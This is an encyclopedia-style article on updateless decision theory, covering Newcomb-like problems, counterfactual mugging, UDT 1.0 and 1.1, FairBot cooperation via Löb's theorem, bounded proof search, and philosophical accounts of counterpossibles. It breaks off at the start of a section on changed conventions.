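# Logical counterfactuals and logical uncertainty in updateless decision theory

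## Updateless choice and the problems that motivate it

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose decisions others can predict. An agent using UDT works out which rule for acting it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about its present situation, then follows that rule even where a different action now looks better. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the theory in 2009 on the forum LessWrong and revised it in 2010. Much of the later work came from people at or connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, who wanted a decision procedure that an AI able to rewrite itself would have no reason to replace.

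The theory's hardest problems arise because it treats the agent as a computer program. A program's output on a given input is a logical fact, determined by mathematics alone, like whether a distant digit of pi is even. So an agent that weighs an action it will not take has to consider what would follow if a logical fact were different. Claims about what would follow are called logical counterfactuals, and there is no generally accepted account of what makes them true. The agent also has to choose before it has computed everything it could in principle compute, including its own choice. This leaves it with logical uncertainty, which comes from limited computation rather than missing observations. This section begins with simpler theories and the cases where they go wrong, which are the reason to take on these problems.

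### Evidential and causal decision theory

Under both standard theories, the agent maximises expected utility. For each available action, it multiplies the value of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. The theories differ over which probability to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome conditional on the agent's taking the action, so the action counts as evidence about the outcome. Under causal decision theory (CDT), only the action's effects count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts causal dependence with merely evidential dependence. In the version that uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, the agent draws a diagram of what causes what, removes every arrow into its own action, sets the action to the one it is evaluating, and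 recomputes the probabilities of everything the action affects, leaving all other probabilities unchanged.

Evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. For an evidential agent, the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. A causal agent reasons that the opaque box is already either full or empty and that taking both boxes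 adds $1,000 in either case, so it takes both and usually leaves with only $1,000.

A Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program has the same structure. Each copy either cooperates (C) or defects (D), without communicating. With the agent's own move written first, its payoffs are (C,C) = 2, (C,D) = 0, (D,C) = 3 and (D,D) = 1. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, work through the causal calculation. If the other copy cooperates with probability p, held fixed because neither move causes the other, then cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth more for every p, so both copies defect and each gets 1. An evidential agent notices that the moves must match, compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. It also cooperates against an opponent that makes the same move only 90%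 of the time, because the evidential values are then 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

Many philosophers think that the causal agent has this right and is just unlucky in the situations it meets. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. He holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, and that the problem rewards irrationality, since almost everyone who takes one box ends up a millionaire. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one could build a problem that pays only those agents who choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and that nobody should conclude anything from it. But Newcomb's predictor, they argue, pays for a predicted action however the agent arrived at it, and any agent is free to take one box. This answers the charge that the problem is rigged, but it does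 not show that an agent's rationality should be judged by the money it ends up with, which is the point the two sides dispute.

They differ less than they seem to, though. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. The remaining question is whether an agent that never had that chance should act as if it had bound itself.

EDT has done better so far, measured by money. The traditional case against it is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A naive evidential agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Some defenders of EDT answer that an agent with enough self-knowledge would already have felt the urge to smoke, so smoking would give it no new evidence.

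That defence does not work in another case, XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cost $10,000 to repair. A perfect and honest predictor, who knows whether the house has termites, sends the owner a letter if either the house has termites or the owner will pay $100 on receiving it, but not both. The letter demands the $100 and explains all this. An evidential agent that reads it pays, reasoning that if it pays, there are no termites and it loses $100, whereas if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $10,000. A causal agent refuses because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

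Before any letter arrives, an owner who would pay has a higher expected loss than one who would refuse. The owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is sound, and loses 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199 on average. The owner who would refuse gets it only when the house is infested, and loses 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 on average. Termites are equally likely in both cases, so the extra $99 does nothing to prevent them. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version with larger sums, in which a trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal costing it $150 million and a researcher demands $100 million. A program that would pay loses about $100 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

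### Counterfactual mugging

In XOR blackmail the causal agent does as well as any agent could, but Vladimir Nesov found a problem that defeats both theories and published it on LessWrong in March 2009. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states it with small sums. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

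Before the flip, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and being one that refuses has an expected value of $0. After the flip, paying loses $10 and gains nothing. Evidential and causal agents both refuse then, because they have updated on the coin and assign no probability to the branch with the $100. Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*, used stakes of $100 and $10,000, which give the paying policy an expected value of $4,950 before the flip. Nesov stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so the agent cannot console itself that copies in parallel worlds collect the prize. He left readers to decide whether paying counts as winning.

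Both kinds of agent would have agreed to pay if someone had asked early enough. How early depends on the theory, as LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains. An evidential agent will sign up at any time until it sees the coin. A causal agent will sign up only before Omega makes the scan or copy that its prediction relies on. Once the copy exists, nothing the agent does can affect it, and the agent declines even though the result of the flip is still hidden. (If an agent thinks it might itself be the simulation inside Omega's prediction, either theory can lead it to pay.)

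This suggests letting a causal agent rewrite itself, as soon as it can, into one that keeps the commitments it would like to have made. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this simple repair works only for problems that begin after the rewrite. Suppose a blackmailer already has a copy of the agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if studying the code makes him confident that the agent will pay. Modifying itself to refuse would protect the agent, because the blackmailer would foresee the modification too. But the causal agent thinks its own behaviour has no effect on the copy's. If it is sure that the copy will stay unmodified, it expects the virus to come regardless, and it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid being an agent that refuses.

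UDT removes the need to commit in advance. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It judges policies by its prior, the probabilities it holds before observing anything, and uses its observations only to look up which action the policy assigns. This is called policy selection. In counterfactual mugging the updateless agent pays, and in XOR blackmail it refuses to pay. David Gauthier advocated policy selection in 1994, well before Dai, and Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004. Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010.

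An updateless agent's choice therefore depends heavily on its prior. Readers of Nesov's post soon proposed another being, "No-mega", who rewards exactly those agents that would refuse Omega. Suppose No-mega also pays $100, and the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 100p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, about 31%. An updateless agent that has just met Omega still uses the p it started with. Whether that is wise depends on how good its starting beliefs were. The question is harder if the coin is logical, such as the parity of a digit of pi, because a better-informed prior would have settled the outcome.

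### From UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, keeps the evidential formula and drops the observation from it. Write o for the observation, a for an action, u for utility, π* for the agent's own policy, and E for an expectation under the prior. Then the two rules are:

```
EDT:      choose the a that maximises  E[ u | π*(o) = a, and o occurs ]
UDT 1.0:  choose the a that maximises  E[ u | π*(o) = a ]
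```

In counterfactual mugging, where o is "heads, and Omega asks", the second expectation is $45 for paying and $0 for refusing. In XOR blackmail, where o is "the letter arrives", it is −$199 for paying and −$100 for refusing.

UDT 1.0 still picks one action at a time, and Dai found that this can leave an agent unable to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with two buttons. An agent presses either green or red. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and has it press again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture, and it knows these payoffs throughout. Since the agent knows which round it is in, the two rounds are different observations, and UDT 1.0 handles them separately. Suppose its prior assigns probability q to pressing red in the other round, whatever it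 does in this one. Pressing red is then worth 5q and pressing green 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. The same calculation applies in the other round, so the agent presses red both times, as its prior predicted, and collects $5. If the two rounds looked identical, a single choice would determine both presses and the problem would not arise.

Dai's correction came in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. Under UDT 1.1 the agent scores entire policies and then acts on the best one:

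```
UDT 1.1:  choose the policy π that maximises  E[ u | π* = π ],  then do π(o)
```

The button problem has four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent presses green twice regardless of what it expected itself to do. The drawback is that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations.

Updateless decision theory has the agent select a policy and treat its choice as the output of an algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs. The blackmailer's copy of the agent, the twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the model in Omega's head therefore all change with the agent's choice. Soares and Fallenstein point out that selecting policies is not enough by itself, because a causal agent that did so would still treat the copy's behaviour as fixed and give in to the blackmailer who holds its old source code.

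A deterministic program has exactly one policy, so "My policy is π" is a logical fact for that policy and a mathematical falsehood, like "7 is even", for every other. All but one of the policies that a UDT 1.1 agent compares are therefore impossible. A sufficiently accurate prior gives each impossible policy probability zero, and an expectation conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Demski and colleagues handle this by reading π* as a symbol in the agent's own language, so that the condition means something like "I do a". This is neither a contradiction nor a tautology for an agent that does not yet know its own policy.

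The agent still needs beliefs about what follows from "I do a". *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes Dai's original scheme, in which these beliefs come from a function called the mathematical intuition. The agent cares about a list of programs, which stand for the ways the world might be. Given an input X, an output Y and a possible history E of how those programs run, the function returns the probability M(X, Y, E) that they would run that way if the agent answered X with Y. The agent picks the Y that maximizes the sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all histories, where U is its utility function. Dai did not specify how M works. M has to supply probabilities for every output the agent considers, and for all but one of those outputs, the probabilities describe how the world would go if a false mathematical statement were true.

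## Why agents cannot fully simulate one another

Dai's mathematical intuition has to supply beliefs about how other programs run. The surest way to find out what a program does is to run it, as Omega does with its model of the agent, but an agent surrounded by programs its own size cannot run them all. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes that an agent is smaller than the environment that contains it, so it cannot hold a detailed model of the whole environment. Some of the surrounding programs may also be modelling the agent, which creates obstacles that extra memory does not remove.

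### Two programs that run each other

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, Matcher, wins if the faces agree, and the other, Mismatcher, wins if they differ. Suppose both are programs and each receives the other's source code. The obvious strategies are these:

```
Matcher(opponent):     run opponent on Matcher's code;     show the same face
Mismatcher(opponent):  run opponent on Mismatcher's code;  show the other face
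```

Matcher starts by running Mismatcher, which starts by running Matcher, and so on. No level ever returns a face, so neither player shows anything. A faster computer would not help, because if both programs finished with correct predictions, the two faces would have to be both the same and different.

The regress also occurs when a consistent answer exists. If two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma each run the other and copy its move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, but the simulation never ends. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) sets simulation aside for this reason. It also rejects looking directly for a self-consistent pair of moves, since many games have several such pairs or none.

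A cleverer predictor might avoid running its target step by step. But no predictor can be right about every program. Suppose that P takes any program and its input and always halts with an answer. Then someone can write this:

```
Contrary(x):  run P on Contrary's code and x
              if P answers "heads", show tails;  otherwise show heads
```

Suppose a program P always halts and predicts the output of any program it is given. We can then write a program, Contrary, that runs P on Contrary's own source code and outputs something other than what P predicts. A program can refer to its own source code by a standard construction called quining. Contrary halts because P does, and P is wrong about it. A predictor that is never wrong must therefore give no answer for some programs. Alan Turing used a similar diagonal argument to show that no program can decide which programs halt.

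Real predictors have time limits. If P must answer within T steps, Contrary needs T steps plus a few more to reverse the answer, so a program needs slightly more time than P to defeat it. Two agents with time limits face a similar constraint when they try to simulate each other. Simulating a program step by step takes at least as long as running it, and acting on the result takes a little longer. A must therefore run longer than B to finish simulating B, and B must run longer than A to finish simulating A, so at most one of them can succeed. In matching pennies, the agent that succeeds wins every round unless the other flips a real coin. The other agent's code then no longer determines which face it shows, and each wins half the time.

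### Proof instead of simulation

A reader can sometimes work out a program's output without running it, because a proof about a program can be far shorter than the program's run. For example, if a program counts to a trillion and then cooperates regardless of the count, a reader can see that it cooperates without counting.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so PA can express claims about what programs output and what PA itself proves. The notation PA ⊢ φ means that PA has a proof of the sentence φ, and □φ is the arithmetical sentence that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. PA ⊢ φ is a claim about PA from outside, while □φ can appear inside a PA proof.

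Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves □φ → φ, meaning "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ", then PA also proves φ. PA can therefore prove that a proof of φ would be sound only when it can prove φ itself. If φ is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that there is one. PA can then prove each of these lines:

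```
1.  ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)        the diagonal lemma
2.  □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ)     from 1, because PA can chain proofs together
3.  □ψ → □□ψ            if a proof exists, PA can verify that it does
4.  □ψ → □φ             from 2 and 3
5.  □ψ → φ              from 4 and the assumption □φ → φ
6.  ψ                   from 5 and 1
7.  □ψ                  because PA has just proved line 6
8.  φ                   from 5 and 7
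```

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to a program they call FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is less clear what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, as in the regress. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves:

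```
□A → B  and  □B → A           the definition of FairBot
□(A and B) → (□A and □B)      a proof of both yields a proof of each
□(A and B) → (A and B)        from the two lines above
A and B                       Löb's theorem
```

So both cooperate, a result that Vladimir Slepnev found first. The derivation does not require the two programs to have the same code. Earlier work used programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so even an extra comment in one program's code makes both defect. FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different axioms.

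Mutual defection between two FairBots would have been just as consistent. They cooperate because FairBot defects by default and needs a proof that its opponent cooperates before it will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a program that does the reverse, cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two of these programs defect against each other, by the same argument with the moves exchanged, so Löb's theorem favours whichever move requires a proof, regardless of which outcome is better. When one of these programs meets a FairBot, it cooperates and the FairBot defects.

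A causal decision theorist might still say that a FairBot facing another FairBot should defect. If the two print their moves at the same moment in separate rooms, neither move causes the other, so defecting would seem to earn 3 instead of 2. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, replies that no program can get that outcome, because a FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. The causal argument assumes, without justification, the logical counterfactual that if this FairBot had defected, the other would still have cooperated.

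Searching for proofs does not let the players in matching pennies predict each other. Let Matcher show heads if PA proves that Mismatcher shows heads, and tails otherwise. Let Mismatcher show tails if PA proves that Matcher shows heads, and heads otherwise. Suppose PA proves that Matcher shows heads. Then Matcher does show heads, so PA must also prove that Mismatcher shows heads, but Mismatcher's rule makes it show tails. PA therefore has no proof that Matcher shows heads, and Mismatcher shows heads by default. PA cannot prove that Mismatcher does so, because proving that any sentence has no proof would amount to proving PA's own consistency. So Matcher shows tails by default and loses, although neither player has predicted the other. If Mismatcher had instead looked for a proof that Matcher shows tails, with tails as its own default, Matcher would have won.

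The same obstacle affects attempts to improve FairBot. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 2 where defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot does defect against that program, but only because its own search for a proof of cooperation fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails. PrudentBot must therefore search for this second proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

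### Proofs of limited length

These programs are idealisations, since a failed search through infinitely many proofs would never end. Critch's version, FairBot_k, searches only proofs of at most k characters, so it always stops. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs do against each other when k is very large. None gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first, and most expected both programs to find no proof and defect.

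Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other once k is large enough. Here □_k φ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and p(k) is the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with itself. PA proves, for all k at once, that □_k p(k) implies p(k). Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem then implies that, for every k above some threshold, p(k) holds and has a proof short enough for FairBot_k to find. The proof is one general argument with the number k written into it, so it does not have to unroll the regress level by level. Writing k takes few symbols (10^100 needs about 330 binary digits), so the proof's length grows roughly with the logarithm of k. The search limit grows with k itself and eventually exceeds that length.

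The required size of k is unknown. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, along with the more general question of how much longer the proof of φ can be than the proof of □φ → φ. In July 2026, an AI model checking that problem found a gap in Critch's published proof, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis the same month.

In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem for a specific system, PA with two added symbols for the moves, and checked the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Critch had assumed that a proof of length n can be verified inside the system by a proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a polynomial bound of degree 16, which is enough for the theorem. Their result confirms that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Even a modest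 threshold might be impractical, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs do because running the searches is impractical.

The diagonal argument also has a bounded form. Duclaux and colleagues describe AntiBot, which searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that AntiBot defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so it would prove something false. AntiBot therefore defects, but no proof of at most k symbols can show that it does.

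A proof that a search of length k fails may need more than k symbols, which leaves the outcome of even some simple pairings undecided. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular rival, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It cooperates with FairBot_k, but FairBot_k can cooperate in return only if it finds a proof, within its limit of k, that the other program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that finding such a proof would settle an open question in logic, namely whether a system can prove in about n symbols that it contains no contradiction of length up to n.

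### Simulation that stops at random

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler way out of the regress in 2019, which uses no logic at all:

```
with probability ε:  cooperate
otherwise:           run the opponent on this program's code and copy its move
```

When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the regress is certain to end, after 1/ε levels on average (100 if ε is 0.01). The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) states that this is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by submitting another program, even if the two programs use different values of ε.

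Under the payoffs from the previous section, a program that always defects earns 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average, because it meets cooperation with probability ε and defection otherwise. With ε at 0.01 that is 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating. The program that stops at random is slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot, but it needs no theorem prover. Levine reports that the method's proponents consider it more robust than the Löbian argument, and that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have characterised the equilibria that such programs can reach.

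A simulation that ends is not always informative, though. Suppose both players in matching pennies have a random stop, so that each shows heads with probability 0.01 and otherwise simulates the other. Matcher then copies the simulated result, and Mismatcher reverses it. Let m and s be the probabilities that Matcher and Mismatcher show heads. Then m = 0.01 + 0.99s and s = 0.01 + 0.99(1 − m), which gives m ≈ 0.505 and s ≈ 0.500. Every simulation finishes, but each player wins only half the time, as if both had flipped coins. The simulated opponent uses different random numbers from the real one, so running it reveals only how often the opponent shows heads or tails. That is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both programs cooperate every time.

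### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, extra computing time keeps the agent from getting the million dollars, whereas so far it has only helped the agent that has it. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* takes its wording of the problem from Gary Drescher and credits Slepnev with a formal model.

The boxes hold the usual sums, but the predictor is now a program with a strict time limit. It has the agent's source code but not enough time to run it, so it reasons about the code in the abstract, as a programmer might. The agent has the predictor's source code and plenty of time. It runs the predictor to the end, learns the prediction, and compares its options:

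| Prediction the agent has computed | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in each row, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out without running anything, because it sees in the code that the agent will compute the prediction, treat it as settled, and pick the larger amount in that row. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

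Suppose instead that the agent has too little time to run the predictor, and knows only that the predictor is good at reasoning about code like the agent's. If the agent takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen that and filled the box. If it takes both, the box is probably empty. So the agent takes one box and gets the million. The faster agent has the same goals and more knowledge, but gets $999,000 less.

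Evidential decision theory does not help the faster agent, because an agent that already knows the prediction learns nothing about the box from its own choice. UDT 1.1 alone does not help either, because it ignores what the agent observes, and here the agent learned the contents of the box by calculation rather than observation. If the agent's prior includes the results of that calculation, every policy that takes both boxes scores $1,000 more than the corresponding policy that takes one.

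The agent could also use its extra time to defy the predictor, by taking both boxes if the prediction is one box and one box if the prediction is both. The predictor could then not use a sound proof to predict the agent's choice. It would have to fall back on a default answer, and the agent would get $1,001,000 or nothing depending on that default.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, notes that if the agent decides by searching for proofs, the usual form of the problem gives the predictor less time than the agent but stronger axioms. These axioms let the predictor prove what the agent will do, even though the agent can still simulate the predictor. The agent loses because it lets the simulated prediction change its choice. If it ran the predictor, found a prediction of one box, and took one box anyway, it would collect the million, and the predictor could prove that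 it would do so. Demski's remedy is to fix a policy before doing the long calculation, but this leaves open how early to fix it. If two agents both reason this way, each may try to commit before working out what the other will do, a problem known as a commitment race.

The slower agent took one box because the predictor had "probably" foreseen its choice, but none of the methods above defines "probably". An agent that meets an unfamiliar program will usually have neither a proof of what the program does nor time to finish running it. FairBot then defects, even if the program has cooperated in a thousand earlier games, because it treats a likely but unproved statement the same as an unlikely one. Levine makes this point about FairBot and its bounded variants, and concludes that an agent may need graded confidence in statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory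 does not provide such confidence, because it assigns every theorem probability 1 from the start. Logical inductors, which revise their probabilities as they compute, are one attempt to provide it.

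## Whether counterfactuals about logical facts have true answers

An agent with graded confidence could estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate. It would still have to work out what follows from each of its own actions, including the ones it will not take. For example, PA proves that two FairBots cooperate with each other, so it is impossible for either to defect, but Critch and the causal decision theorist disagree about what would follow if one did. Philosophers call counterfactuals with an impossible "if" clause counterpossibles, and they disagree about whether any are false.

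### Why decision theory seems to need them

The case for counterpossibles, which Soares and Fallenstein (2015) make in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent chooses by comparing what would happen if it took each of its options.
2. If the agent is a deterministic program, its code and input fix a single output, so it is logically impossible for it to take any other option.
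3. If every counterpossible is trivially true, then everything would happen if the agent took an option that it does not take.

If all counterpossibles are true, any option the agent rejects would have led to both the best outcome and the worst, so the agent has no grounds for preferring one option to another.

People seem to choose by comparing what would happen under each option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) reports psychological evidence that people who think about how they could have done better persist longer and improve more at related tasks than people who think about how things could have been worse. This does not show that rational choice requires counterfactuals, because evidential decision theory compares options by conditional probabilities, without counterfactuals.

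The claim of logical impossibility is stronger than ordinary determinism. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) explains that, on standard theories, if the past and the laws of nature fix what a person does, a world where she chooses differently must either break a law or have different initial conditions. David Lewis accepted a broken law, which he called a small miracle. Both kinds of world are strange, but neither contains a contradiction. A program's output, however, depends only on arithmetic, which is the same in every possible world.

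A computer running the program could still malfunction and print the wrong answer. If the agent chose only what its own machine printed, its other options would be possible, and a causal decision theorist could ask what they would lead to. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, a fault in one machine would not affect the other, so the agent would defect, as causal agents do. Soares and Fallenstein argue that to reach mutual cooperation, the agent must suppose that the algorithm both machines run gives a different output than it actually does, which is impossible.

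### The orthodox account

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard theory of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On this theory, a counterfactual is true if its second clause holds in all the possible worlds that are most similar to the actual world among those where the "if" clause is true. When there are no possible worlds where the "if" clause is true, the counterfactual is trivially true, just as "all the unicorns in this room are asleep" is true of a room without unicorns. Lewis imagined someone reacting to an impossible supposition with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

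Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so presumably could not have been fish. On the orthodox account, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, so if whales had been fish, their behaviour would have been different and also exactly the same. The same problem arises for an agent whose program chooses one box in Newcomb's problem. On this account, it is true that the agent would have got $1,001,000 if it had taken both boxes, but also true that it would have got $1,000 and that it would have got nothing.

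Some counterpossibles still seem better than others, even though formally everything follows from a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein mention P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, and the description would seem just as good after someone proved that P does not equal NP.

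Williamson thinks such impressions are misleading and come from rules of thumb that work for ordinary counterfactuals but fail for impossible ones. He compares his opponents to the logicians who for centuries refused to accept "all Fs are Gs" as true when there are no Fs, which made their logic worse. If he is right, agents can still choose, but decision theory has to compare options by something other than counterfactuals.

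### Impossible worlds

The opposing view adds worlds where impossible things are true. Daniel Nolan defended it in 1997, and Berto, French, Priest and Ripley did so in 2018. Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* sets out a version based on theirs. Any set of sentences can serve as an impossible world, and the sentences in the set are the ones true there. A selection function picks the closest worlds for each "if" clause, whether or not they are possible. "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would go on as usual" can now be false, because in the closest worlds where water is hydrogen peroxide, it poisons living things.

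This freedom leaves counterfactuals with almost no logic. Kocurek and Jerzak prove that unless one restricts the selection function, the only valid inferences are those that remain valid when each counterfactual is replaced with an unrelated sentence. For example, suppose that if an agent defected, it would get $1 and its twin would get $1. It does not follow that if the agent defected, it would get $1, because "P and Q" can be true at an impossible world where P is not. Philosophers have proposed restrictions, such as counting every possible world as closer than any impossible one, but they disagree about even the simplest restrictions. Nolan doubts that "if P were true, P would be true" always holds, and offers "if nothing were true, nothing would be true" as a possible exception.

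An agent playing against its twin would need such a theory to determine which of two impossible worlds is closer. Let A be the program that both twins run, and suppose that A actually cooperates. In the first impossible world, A defects wherever it runs, and the agent gets 1. In the second, A defects when this agent runs it but cooperates when the twin does, and the agent gets 3. Both worlds contain a contradiction. In the first, A's output does not match the steps of its computation, and in the second, A gives two outputs for the same input. An updateless agent treats the first world as closer and cooperates, while a causal agent treats the second as closer and defects.

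The theory of impossible worlds can describe this disagreement but gives no reason to side with either agent. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, holds that decision theories disagree mainly about which facts an agent should hold fixed when it compares its options. A selection function only records an answer to that question. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would break if an algorithm returned a different output than it really does, and how that would affect other algorithms. They say it is unclear whether these questions are meaningful.

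### An ordering from computability theory

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, describes a field in which mathematicians do agree about counterpossibles. No algorithm can solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops), the validity problem (whether a given sentence of predicate logic is logically valid) or the problem of arithmetical truth (whether a given sentence of arithmetic is true). Now compare two claims:

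- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could solve the halting problem.
- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could decide arithmetical truth.

Mathematicians accept that if there were an algorithm for deciding validity, there would be one for deciding halting, but they reject the same claim about arithmetical truth. They reach these verdicts with oracle machines, abstract computers that can look up the correct answers to one chosen problem. A machine that can look up answers about validity can use them to decide halting, but not arithmetical truth. Yet both claims start from an impossibility, because no algorithm for deciding validity exists. Algorithms are abstract objects, and on the usual view an abstract object that does not exist could not have existed.

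Jenny points out that standard textbooks introduce relative computability through claims of this form. If these claims were all trivially true, every unsolvable problem would reduce to every other, and the field could study only which problems are solvable.

Williamson has an argument that applies here. "An algorithm solves the validity problem" and "an algorithm solves the validity problem and no algorithm does" are true in exactly the same possible worlds, because neither is true in any. If sentences that are true in the same possible worlds can replace each other in a counterfactual, the claim about arithmetical truth is equivalent to a counterfactual that starts from an outright contradiction, and it is much less obvious that this second counterfactual is false. Jenny answers that such replacements are legitimate only if all impossible suppositions are alike, which is the point in dispute.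 This answer seems right, and it leaves simplicity as the main support for the orthodox account.

The more serious objection is that the textbook claims may be shorthand for the consistent claim that some algorithm would solve the halting problem if it had all the answers about validity. Jenny accepts that this paraphrase gives the right verdicts, but replies that Hartley Rogers's influential textbook relies on readers understanding reducibility through counterpossibles, without the idea of an algorithm that has such answers. That is better evidence of how mathematicians learn reducibility than of whether they need impossible worlds. A similar paraphrase would be useful in decision theory. The agent could ask what its environment would produce if every call to the agent's program received a certain answer, without supposing that the program really returns that answer. Functional decision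 theory, discussed in the next section, takes roughly this approach.

Jenny also shows how mathematics can order worlds. Computability theorists sort problems into Turing degrees, which are classes of equally hard problems. Each of Jenny's worlds is a collection of degrees whose problems count as solvable there. In the actual world, these are only the problems that algorithms can actually solve, and more problems are solvable in more distant worlds. The closest world where the validity problem is solvable adds whatever reduces to it, including the halting problem, and nothing else. An outright contradiction still isn't true in any world, so counterfactuals that begin with one remain trivial.

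This ordering doesn't help an agent. Jenny's worlds differ only in which problems algorithms can solve, and each of these problems covers infinitely many cases. But A's output on one input is a finite fact that anyone can check by running A. If A cooperates, it cooperates in all of Jenny's worlds, so we can't use them to work out what would follow if it defected.

### Changed conventions

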